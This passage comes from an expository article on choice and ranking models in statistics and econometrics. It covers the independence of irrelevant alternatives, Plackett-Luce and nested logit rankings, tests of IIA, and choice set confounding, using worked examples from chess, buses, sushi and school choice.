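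Most applied models exclude such cases because each score is a fixed value plus noise, and the joint distribution of the noise does not depend on the fixed values. Yellott proved in 1980 that if two models of this kind can produce the same choice probabilities, they can also produce the same ranking probabilities. A model of this kind that matches the logit's choice probabilities therefore has Plackett-Luce rankings, even if its noise is correlated.

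When the noise is also independent and has the same distribution for every item, IIA requires Gumbel noise. Yellott's 1977 paper shows that choices from pairs alone can't establish that the noise is Gumbel, because some other distributions give the same pairwise probabilities.

### Chess ratings

The two chess rating systems that Lambrecht compares illustrate sorting with IIA, under the US Chess Federation's Gumbel scores, and without it, under FIDE's normal scores. Suppose player A beats B with probability 0.75 and beats C with probability 0.75, while B and C are equally strong. If each player has one score for the whole tournament, A's final place has these probabilities:

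| Place of A | Gumbel scores | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | 0.620 |
| Second | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| Third | 0.100 | 0.120 |

A's average place is 1.5 in both systems, but with normal scores A wins the tournament slightly more often than IIA would imply.

Suppose the organisers send the winner home and hold a new tournament for second place. With Gumbel scores, the ranking probabilities don't change. With normal scores, A ranks above B with probability 0.620 + 0.190 × 0.75 = 0.763, so the probability now depends on whether C competes.

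The difference is small, which fits Marden's conjecture that all "reasonable" noise distributions give roughly the same choice probabilities. Marden admits that the terms are vague, and the conjecture concerns independent noise. Lambrecht adds that it is debatable whether a player's performance is unaffected by who else takes part. If it is affected, neither system's scores have pairwise order independence.

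Treating a ranking as a series of separate choices can mislead an analyst if the noise departs even slightly from Gumbel. In the normal model, when C comes first, A beats B for second place with probability 0.683 instead of 0.75. A's and B's scores must both be below C's, and with normal scores this reduces A's advantage. An analyst who fitted a separate logit to each place would find weaker preferences for second place than for first.

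Researchers who see such weakening in surveys often attribute it to the effort of ranking. Nair, Bhat and colleagues argue that it may come from using the wrong model. They compare the rank-ordered logit with a rank-ordered probit, which sorts items by normally distributed scores, and find that the probit makes better use of ranking data.

### Two buses and a car

Correlated scores can make the difference much larger. In the earlier nested logit with λ = 0.5 and equal utilities, the car has a first-choice probability of 0.414, each bus has 0.293, and any two options are equally likely to be chosen when only those two are offered.

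Under sorting, the ranking with the blue bus first, the car second and the red bus last has probability 0.5 − 0.414 = 0.086, by the formula for three items. Under repeated selection it has probability 0.293 × 0.5 = 0.146. The full comparison is:

| Ranking | Sorting | Repeated selection |
|---|---|---|
| Car, bus, bus (each order of the buses) | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| Bus, car, bus (each order of the buses) | 0.086 | 0.146 |
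| Bus, bus, car (each order of the buses) | 0.207 | 0.146 |

Sorting puts the car first, second and last with probabilities 0.414, 0.172 and 0.414. Repeated selection gives 0.414, 0.293 and 0.293. Under sorting, a given bus ranks above the car with probability 0.5, the same as the probability of choosing that bus when only it and the car are available. Under repeated selection, the bus ranks above the car with probability 0.439.

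The difference arises because someone who picks one bus probably likes buses. Under sorting, if one bus comes first, the other takes second place with probability 0.414/0.586 = 0.707. Repeated selection draws new scores, so the preference for buses is lost and the second bus has only an even chance against the car. In general, the sorted probability is 2 to the power −λ, and the gap grows as the buses become more alike:

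| λ for the buses | Second bus beats the car after the first bus wins, under sorting | A given bus ranks above the car, under repeated selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.388 |
| close to 0 | 1.000 | 0.375 |

For every λ, the middle-column probability would be 0.5 under repeated selection, and the last-column probability would be 0.5 under sorting.

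Repeated selection can still reproduce the sorted rankings, as it can any distribution over rankings of three items, but it needs a different choice model. In that model, people choose a bus over the car with probability 0.707 when only those two remain. An analyst who fitted an unrestricted choice model to the sorted rankings would get this figure and might use it to predict choices in a city that offers one bus and a car. The correct prediction is 0.5, because 0.707 applies only to people who have already ranked the other bus first.

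### A shock that the nest shares

The nested logit can be written with an explicit term for the preference for buses. Ben-Akiva and Lerman conjectured in 1985 that the noise in an item's score is the sum of a part specific to the item and a part shared by the whole nest. Cardell (1997) gave a formula for the distribution of the shared part but, as Galichon (2019) points out in *On the Representation of the Nested Logit Model*, never showed that the density is nonnegative. Galichon gives a complete proof in two lines.

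Let ε be a standard Gumbel variable, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Let Z be an independent positive variable with what is known as a positive stable distribution, for which the average of exp(−tZ) is exp(−t^λ) for every t ≥ 0. Such a variable exists for every λ above zero and no greater than one. Then

P(ε + log Z ≤ x) = average of exp(−Z exp(−x)) = exp(−exp(−λx)).

It follows that λ(ε + log Z) is a standard Gumbel variable. In the nested logit, each item has its own ε, but all items in a nest share the same Z. Each item's noise alone is therefore Gumbel, and the correlation between the noise of any two items in a nest is 1 − λ². For the buses, the correlation is 0.75.

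The car is alone in its nest, so its λ has no effect and can also be set to 0.5. This gives all three items independent Gumbel noise on the same scale once the shared shocks are fixed, so the traveller chooses by an ordinary logit. The weights are the bus shock for each bus and the car shock for the car.

A simplified example with two kinds of day shows how the first choice gives information about the shock. Suppose the two buses have weight 4 each and the car has weight 1 on half of all days, and the buses have weight 1 each and the car has weight 4 on the other half. A bus comes first with probability 8/9 on the first kind of day and 1/3 on the second. If a bus comes first, the probability that the day is of the first kind is therefore 8/11. The second bus then beats the car with probability 8/11 × 4/5 + 3/11 × 1/5 ≈ 0.64. If the kind of day were drawn again before the second choice, this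 probability would be 0.5. The nested logit averages over a continuous range of shocks and gives 0.707.

Only the shared shocks have to stay the same from one choice to the next. Given those shocks, the choices follow a logit, so redrawing each item's own noise makes no difference. The sorted nested logit is therefore a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, one for each possible set of shocks. Galichon's printed formula mistakenly extends this logit form to nests with different values of λ, where the items have noise on different scales even after the shocks are fixed. The formula is correct when all nests have the same λ, which can be arranged here.

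### The order within the nest

Sorting and repeated selection do give the same distribution for the order of items within a nest. Under sorting, the shared shock adds the same amount to every member's score, so their order depends only on each item's utility V(i) plus λ times its own Gumbel noise. The order within the nest therefore follows a Plackett-Luce model with weights exp(V(i)/λ), which are the weights w(i) in the nested logit formula.

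Each nest has nested IIA on every choice set, and the choices within it follow a logit with weights w, so repeated selection gives the same order by the corrected version of Proposition 6 of Ragain and Ugander.

This argument needs more than nested IIA, because the full set of items always has nested IIA, yet sorting and repeated selection can order it differently. Whether the two methods agree inside a nest depends on the Gumbel noise left after the shared shock cancels.

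In the earlier nested logit with bus weights of 3 and 1, the blue bus ranks above the red one with probability 3/4 under both methods. But the odds depend on the places that the buses take, and there the two methods differ:

| Places taken by the buses | Sorting | Repeated selection |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2.49 to 1 | 2.37 to 1 |
| First and third | 5.10 to 1 | 4.10 to 1 |
| Second and third | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

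### Nested logits for ranking data

The nested rank-ordered logit, which the econometricians Dagsvik and Liu introduced in 2009, is a ranking model that builds on the nested logit and uses sorting. Oviedo and Yoo explain in *A latent class nested logit model for rank-ordered data* that for three items, it calculates the probability of each ranking as a difference between two choice probabilities. Yellott used the same formula, and it gives the sorted probabilities for the buses above.

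Oviedo and Yoo applied the model to a survey of 450 visitors to the Alcornocales Natural Park in southern Spain. In each of eight scenarios, nearly all the visitors ranked two programmes for replanting cork oaks and the option of doing nothing. The two programmes formed a nest. The estimate of λ from first choices alone was 0.16, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The full rankings gave a precise estimate of 0.26. At that value, if all three options were equally attractive, a visitor who put one programme first would put the other second with probability 0.84. Repeated selection from the same nested logit would give 0.5.

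Oviedo and Yoo then allowed for four groups of visitors with different tastes. People who ranked one programme above doing nothing tended to rank the other above it too, and the groups explained almost all of this tendency, leaving little correlation within the nest. Like the shared shock, a visitor's group stays the same throughout the ranking. If the groups account for all of the correlation, sorting and repeated selection agree within each group. They still differ for the visitors as a whole if the group is drawn again before each choice.

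With more than three items, differences between choice probabilities no longer give the probability of every ranking. When all nests have the same λ, an analyst can simulate the shared shocks, calculate a ranking's Plackett-Luce probability for each draw and average the results. Galichon suggests this kind of simulation for choice probabilities, and the same steps work for rankings.

First choices alone cannot show whether people sort a fixed set of scores. Luparello (2026), in *A Sequential Foundation for Two-Level Nested Logit*, proves that nested logit choice probabilities also arise when people learn their tastes in stages. In the bus example, the traveller would first choose between the car and the buses, knowing only a general taste for each, and would learn each bus's score only after deciding to take a bus. If both buses then scored lower than the car, sorting the final scores would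 put the car first, although the traveller chose a bus.

Luparello's process works for any positive λ, while the shared-shock construction requires λ to be at most one. In the earlier example with λ = 2, adding the red bus raises the blue bus's probability from 0.10 to 0.154. The sorting formula would therefore give the order red bus, blue bus, car a negative probability, 0.10 − 0.154, while repeated selection still gives valid probabilities.

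## Do real rankings fit IIA, and how can one tell?

Most collections of real rankings depart from IIA, and models that don't assume it usually predict them better than the Plackett-Luce model does. Pooling rankings from people with different but fixed tastes can produce such departures, so they don't establish that anyone's preference between two items changes with the choice set.

### Tests on single choices

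Hausman and McFadden (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, noted that analysts mostly assumed IIA without testing it. In their best-known test, the analyst fits a logit to all the choices, then drops one option along with everyone who chose it, and fits the logit again. Under IIA, both fits estimate the same preferences and should differ only by chance. For a single coefficient, such as the effect of price, the test statistic is

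(second estimate − first estimate)² / (variance of the second − variance of the first).

If the estimates are 1.10 and 1.40, with variances 0.01 and 0.03, the statistic is (1.40 − 1.10)²/(0.03 − 0.01) = 4.5. Under IIA, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the analyst would reject IIA at the 5% level. Hausman and McFadden also proposed fitting a nested logit and checking whether its dissimilarity parameter λ differs from one.

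The second fit uses less data, so its variance should be larger. In practice the estimated difference in variances is sometimes negative, which can make the statistic negative too, though that should be impossible. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, traces this to how analysts estimate the variance and proposes a correction.

A more basic difficulty is that the test can be run even if nobody has faced the smaller choice set. Suppose 60 people choose a, 20 choose b and 20 choose c, and the logit has one free weight per item and no other variables. After the analyst drops c and the people who chose it, the odds of a against b are still 60 to 20, so the two fits always agree, whatever people would do if c were really missing. The test can reject only if the model also contains variables such as price or income, and a rejection may then mean that the analyst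 has misjudged how those variables affect choices. Rouwendal concludes in *Specification Tests for The Multinomial Logit Model Revisited* that tests of this kind detect errors in the assumed utilities and are uninformative about IIA. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, stresses that data from a single choice set can still disprove a multinomial logit. Both can be right, because a logit with the wrong formula for the effect of income can fail the test even if the odds between items are the same in every choice set.

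### Tests on rankings

A ranking does include choices from smaller sets, because each pick leaves fewer items. The Plackett-Luce model uses the same weights for every place, so an analyst can estimate the weights separately from first choices and from later ones and compare them. The econometricians Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud developed tests of this kind for ranked data in 1987. According to *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice* (Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues, 2023), Hausman and Ruud also proposed a model in which noise increases down the ranking, on the view that people take more care over their top choices.

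A difference between places is not enough to identify its cause. In the earlier chess example with normal scores, preferences look weaker for second place than for first. Hausman and Ruud's model can match this if the noise is about 1.5 times as large for the second choice, even though nobody in the example became careless or tired.

The Plackett-Luce model combines IIA with Luce's ranking postulate, that people rank by repeated selection, so a poor fit may be due to either one. Separating them requires data on choices made outside the ranking task. Skvoretz and colleagues had such data in their 1974 study of occupational prestige. They found "qualified support" for the choice axiom, but the ranking postulate did not hold up. They concluded that Luce's theory could still provide a scale of prestige, as long as researchers who use rankings structure the task appropriately. If that result holds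 more widely, some of the misfit that later studies find in rankings comes from the ranking postulate and not from IIA.

### How much data a general test needs

These tests look for particular kinds of departure from IIA. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that to detect any departure of a given size, a test needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of items. If the test covers only choices from pairs, the number grows in proportion to the number of items.

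A rough calculation, which is not their proof, shows why. For ten items, an unrestricted choice model has 4,088 more free parameters than a logit, so choices can depart from IIA in that many independent ways. A test that adds up the evidence on d possible departures also adds up their chance variation, which grows like the square root of d. The data needed to detect a departure of fixed total size therefore grows at the same rate. If people choose only from pairs, d is 36 with ten items and 171 with twenty, so doubling the items a little more than doubles the data required. If they choose from every possible set, d rises from 4,088 to 9,437,166, and the data required grows 48-fold.

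Luce thought that a test would take thousands of observations. The practical response is to test IIA against a specific model that allows violations of it. For ten items, the context-dependent model, for example, has only 80 more free parameters than the logit. Such a test needs much less data, but it can miss departures from IIA that the chosen model doesn't include.

### Restaurants, music and transport

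Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, used several statistical tests to count how often IIA failed across a variety of datasets. These included clicks on types of Japanese restaurant in search results, choices of transport, and the genre that users of the music service Last.fm played next, when it was one of the last three they had heard. In *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, Tomkins answers the question of whether IIA holds with "Sometimes yes, sometimes no".

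Where IIA fails, analysts often turn to a nested logit. They usually guess the nests, fit the model and test whether it improves on the plain logit, but this is impractical with many items and many different choice sets. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins instead construct the nests from the data. Their basic algorithm assumes an oracle, a source that gives the exact choice probabilities for any set the analyst asks about. They prove that the algorithm is optimal under this assumption.

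With exact probabilities, three items are enough to identify a nest. In the earlier nested logit, the two buses are the only pair whose odds are the same with or without the third option. Real data give only noisy frequencies, and only for the choice sets that occurred, so the researchers used a modified algorithm for their own datasets.

These were single choices, not rankings, and people's tastes probably influenced many of the choice sets. For instance, the last three genres someone played reveal a lot about what that person likes.

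### Predicting rankings

Ragain and Ugander tested ranking models by prediction. They divided each dataset into five parts, fitted each model to four, tested it on the held-out fifth, and repeated this until every part had been held out once. They scored the models by average negative log-likelihood, where the negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to a held-out ranking. Lower values are better, and a drop of 0.69 means the model typically gives the observed ranking twice the probability.

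The data included a survey of sushi preferences, 2002 ballots from three Irish constituencies, finishing orders from a season of NASCAR races, and search engine rankings. The table gives the results for repeated selection with three choice models. For the context-dependent model, it shows the best of three versions.

| Data | Rankings | Plackett-Luce | Context-dependent | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
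| Sushi, 10 kinds | 5,000 | 14.24 | 13.47 | 13.91 |
| Dublin North, 12 candidates | 43,942 | 8.36 | 7.59 | 8.15 |
| Dublin West, 9 candidates | 29,988 | 6.36 | 5.86 | 6.12 |
| Meath, 14 candidates | 64,081 | 8.46 | 7.56 | 8.05 |
| NASCAR, 74 drivers | 35 | 113.0 | 102.6 | 95.6 |
| Search engines, 727 datasets | 12,838 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 51 small datasets | 11,956 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| The 10 of these with complete rankings | 5,116 | 5.52 | 5.53 | 5.20 |

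Guessing at random among the 3,628,800 possible sushi rankings would score 15.10. The Plackett-Luce model improves on this by 0.86, and the context-dependent model improves on it by another 0.77, so Plackett-Luce misses nearly as much of the pattern as it captures. The standard errors are 0.02, so chance can't explain the difference. The evidence from the small datasets is weaker. On the ten with complete rankings, the context-dependent model did no better than Plackett-Luce, although the Markov chain model did better.

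Much of the Markov chain model's large gain on NASCAR may come from predicting which drivers finish, not in what order. Most races had between 34 and 37 finishers, but Ragain and Ugander's setup treats every place as a choice from all the season's drivers not yet ranked, including those who didn't finish or even take part. If someone knew which 36 drivers would finish and guessed their order at random, the score would be 95.7, almost exactly that of the Markov chain model. The model's advantage was greatest in the bottom ten places, where telling finishers from other drivers matters most.

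The Mallows model scored 34.94 on the sushi data, far worse than the 15.10 of a random guess. Since the Mallows model with θ = 0 is a random guess, a proper fit can't score noticeably worse than that. The poor score must come from the fitting procedure, so it isn't evidence against the model.

### Where the gains come from

On the elections, the models without IIA predicted the first choice about as well as Plackett-Luce did, and improved on it most for the places just below first. This is expected, because every voter's first choice comes from the full list of candidates, and a logit can match any set of first-choice shares exactly. IIA restricts the rankings only by linking those shares to the later choices, so we can detect its failure only in the later choices.

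The richer models also predicted the third choice better than the fourth, even though fewer candidates remain for the fourth. Ragain and Ugander suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. Once a voter has ranked two candidates from a party, a third from the same party is a good guess.

Direction mattered for sushi as well. When Ragain and Ugander fitted a logit to the same rankings from the bottom up, it scored 14.13, slightly better than the 14.24 from the top down. The last places were also somewhat easier to predict than the first ones, perhaps because people agree more about which sushi they dislike. Direction made almost no difference for the context-dependent model, which scored 13.49 and 13.47.

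In their 2020 follow-up, Seshadri and colleagues kept the Plackett-Luce and context-dependent results but left out the Markov chain model, so the best NASCAR score in that paper is 102.6. They refitted the Mallows model, but its sushi score of 22.23 is still worse than a random guess.

They also proved that, with n items and ℓ complete rankings, the expected squared error of the Plackett-Luce estimates is at most a constant times n/ℓ. For the full context-dependent model, the proven bound is a constant times n⁷/ℓ, although in simulations the error behaved more like n²/ℓ. If the simulations are a good guide, doubling the number of items requires four times as many rankings for the same accuracy, rather than the 128 times the proof allows for. Both rates are far better than the exponential growth in the data needed for a fully general test.

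### School choice in San Francisco

Awadelkarim and colleagues applied similar models to families' rankings of kindergarten programmes in San Francisco. They fitted the models to the 2017–18 lists of 5,115 households, which ranked about ten of 154 programmes on average, and tested them on the following year's lists. Their logit already included distance from home, siblings at the school, home language and other facts about each family.

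The context-dependent model was no better than this logit for first choices, but considerably better for lower places. Most of the large effects it found were between programmes of the same type. For example, a family that had ranked one special education programme was much more likely to rank another. Even a version that predicted all the later choices from only the first was considerably better than the logit.

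Awadelkarim and colleagues also tried giving each place in the ranking its own weights, while pulling the weights for neighbouring places towards each other. This improved predictions of first choices but did little for lower ones. If families' lower choices differed mainly because everyone became tired or careless, separate weights for each place should have helped more. The lower choices depended instead on which programmes the particular family had already chosen.

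They prove that one can describe the context-dependent model in two ways, and the reason is simple. Let u(i,z) be the effect on item i's utility of having item z on offer. The sum of these effects over the items that remain equals the sum over all items other than i, which never changes, minus the sum over the items already chosen. So a model in which the remaining items influence the choice is also a model in which the earlier choices do, with the signs reversed. (This works for sums of effects, but not for the averages in the paper's printed formula.)

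The model's fit for the special education programmes therefore has two possible explanations. Each programme may make the others less attractive as long as it is on offer, or a family's first choice may reveal that the family needs special education. The second is far more plausible, and the researchers describe the model as picking up signals about the household. A ranking model can thus violate IIA and predict well even if no family's preferences depend on the choice set.

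### Two groups with fixed tastes

Suppose half of all people have the fixed ranking abc, and the other half have cba. Each person always chooses the available item they rank highest, so adding or removing items never changes anyone's preference between two others.

In the pooled rankings, a and c each come first half the time, and b always comes second. If an analyst treats these rankings as repeated choices by a single chooser, they look like an extreme violation of IIA, because b is never chosen when all three items are available but is always chosen over a or c alone.

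The Plackett-Luce model fits these rankings badly. Its best fit, with b's weight 1.41 times that of a and c, gives each of the two observed rankings a probability of 0.172, barely above the 1/6 of a random guess. An unrestricted choice model gives each a probability of 1/2. With 100 people, twice the difference in log-likelihood is 214, far above the 7.8 at which a standard test with three degrees of freedom rejects IIA. But a model with two groups of people, each with a fixed ranking, also gives both rankings a probability of 1/2, so it fits as well as the unrestricted model while explaining the data in the opposite way.

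If a researcher offered everyone only b and c, half would choose b. The pooled odds of b against c would then be 1 to 1, compared with zero when a is also available, so averaging over different tastes is enough to break IIA. A separate effect exaggerates the change in the rankings, because only people who put a first go on to choose between b and c, and all of them prefer b.

The first effect can arise in ordinary choice data even when no pooled probability is zero. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025), which develops tests for judgements of similarity, gives an example with two groups. The odds of choosing a over b are 2 to 3 in the first group and 9 to 1 in the second, whether the third option is c or d. Most of the second group chooses c when it is available, and half of the first group chooses d when it is available. If the groups are the same size,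 the pooled odds of a over b are therefore 0.8 to 1 with c and 2.75 to 1 with d.

### When tastes determine the choice set

The second effect is an instance of what Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, call choice set confounding. It arises when people's tastes affect both the choice set they face and what they choose from it. In their example, cat people choose a dog a quarter of the time and dog people choose one three quarters of the time. Nobody ever chooses a fish. But dog people are more likely to visit a shop that sells fish. In a population of 1,600, the numbers are:

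| Choice set | Cat people | Dog people | Share choosing a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 0.70 |

Adding the fish appears to make dogs more popular. No random utility model allows an added option to make another more popular, and neither does a mixture of logits if everyone faces the same choice sets. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if tastes can influence the choice set, a mixture of logits can reproduce any choice probabilities. So without information about the choosers, nobody can tell this confounding from a real effect of the choice set.

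Evidence against IIA can weaken once a model includes facts about each chooser. Tomlinson and colleagues re-examined the San Francisco commuting and shopping data that Ragain and Ugander had used in 2016 to support the Markov chain model. Adding context effects to a plain logit raised the log-likelihood by 85 for commuting and 96 for shopping, both highly significant. Once the model included facts about each traveller, the gains fell to 20 and 29 and were no longer significant at the 5% level. They fell because the choice sets depended on the traveller's circumstances. The people who prepared the data had inferred the sets from survey answers, counting driving as an option, for example, only if the respondent had a licence and the household had a car.

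In hotel bookings on Expedia, by contrast, context effects raised the log-likelihood almost as much with facts about the customer (by 2,294) as without them (by 2,345). Some of these effects may be real, but the length of a stay and the number of children in the party don't capture everything about a customer's taste in hotels.

One remedy is to weight each choice by the inverse of the probability that someone like the chooser would face that choice set. In the pet example, the 300 cat people offered only cats and dogs had a 3/4 chance of facing that set, so they count as 400. The 300 dog people had a 1/4 chance, so they count as 1,200. The weighted share choosing a dog is then 0.625, and the same calculation for the set with fish also gives 0.625. For Expedia, this weighting made customers appear much less averse to high prices and reduced, but did not remove, the apparent context effects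 of price.

The method requires that the recorded facts about people account for every link between their tastes and their choice sets, and that everyone has some chance of facing every set. An analyst can instead include the facts directly in the choice model, as in the San Francisco analysis, but then the facts must account for all the differences in taste, which is often a harder condition to meet. The two methods can also be combined. If an analyst has no facts about the choosers, Tomlinson and colleagues suggest grouping people by the choice sets they faced and fitting a separate model to each group.

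### Remedies for rankings

Repeated selection creates this kind of confounding even if everyone ranks the same list. The items left for second place depend on what a person put first, and therefore on that person's tastes. Weighting fails in the example with abc and cba because people with the ranking abc never choose between a and b after placing c first. Weighting can work if tastes overlap more and the analyst knows who belongs to which group, but then it is simpler to fit each group separately.

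If the groups are unknown, the analyst can estimate them from the rankings. In the earlier survey of park visitors, four groups with different tastes explained almost all of the apparent nesting. Such models can be distinguished from an unrestricted choice model only with more than three items, since repeated selection can produce any distribution over the rankings of three items.

Complete rankings of four or more items can provide some evidence about which explanation is right. If the same choice model applies to every pick, then once a and b have taken the top two places, the choice between c and d does not depend on which of a and b came first. If people differ in taste, it usually does, because putting a before b is evidence about a person's tastes. An analyst can therefore check, among people who ranked a and b in the top two places, whether c beats d equally often when a came first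 and when b did. A difference would count against any explanation based on a single choice model, however much that model departs from IIA. No difference would be less informative, since some mixtures of tastes also produce none.

An experiment could avoid the problem by assigning choice sets at random. If a random half of the subjects ranked a, b and c and the other half chose only between b and c, tastes could not influence who faced the pair. Comparing the second group's choices with those the first group made after ranking a first would test the ranking postulate for the population as a whole. To test whether individuals obey IIA, researchers would also have to offer the same people several choice sets, many times each.

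### Nested IIA in ranking data

No one appears to have published a direct test of nested IIA on rankings. In their data analysis, Ragain and Ugander compare only how well whole models predict. The nearest evidence comes from the San Francisco schools, where Awadelkarim and colleagues also fitted a nested logit with seven nests, such as special education and Spanish-language programmes. It improved only marginally on the plain logit and did much worse than the context-dependent model.

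That result counts against one nested model, not against nested IIA in general. The researchers used repeated selection, so a family's general preference for special education doesn't carry over from one choice to the next, just as the traveller's preference for buses didn't in the earlier example. Ranking one special education programme only removes it from a large nest, which barely changes the probabilities of the others. For a family that had put such a programme first, the nested logit's predictions for second place were almost the same as for first place. Sorting by a nested logit would preserve the family's general preference, but the researchers did not try it.

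A direct test would be fairly simple. Suppose the rankings come from repeated selection and a pair of items, a and b, has nested IIA on every choice set. Then a beats b with the same probability whichever other items rank above both. For the sushi data, an analyst could split the 5,000 rankings by whether a third kind, such as sea urchin, ranks above both a and b, and compare how often a beats b in the two groups. For a larger subset, the analyst would make the same comparison separately for each set of its members still available.

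Under the Plackett-Luce model, every pair would pass, apart from chance variation. If only the pairs inside certain groups passed, that would be evidence for nested IIA within those groups. A failure would again have two possible explanations. In the example with abc and cba, b beats c exactly when a comes first, even though each person's preference between b and c is fixed.
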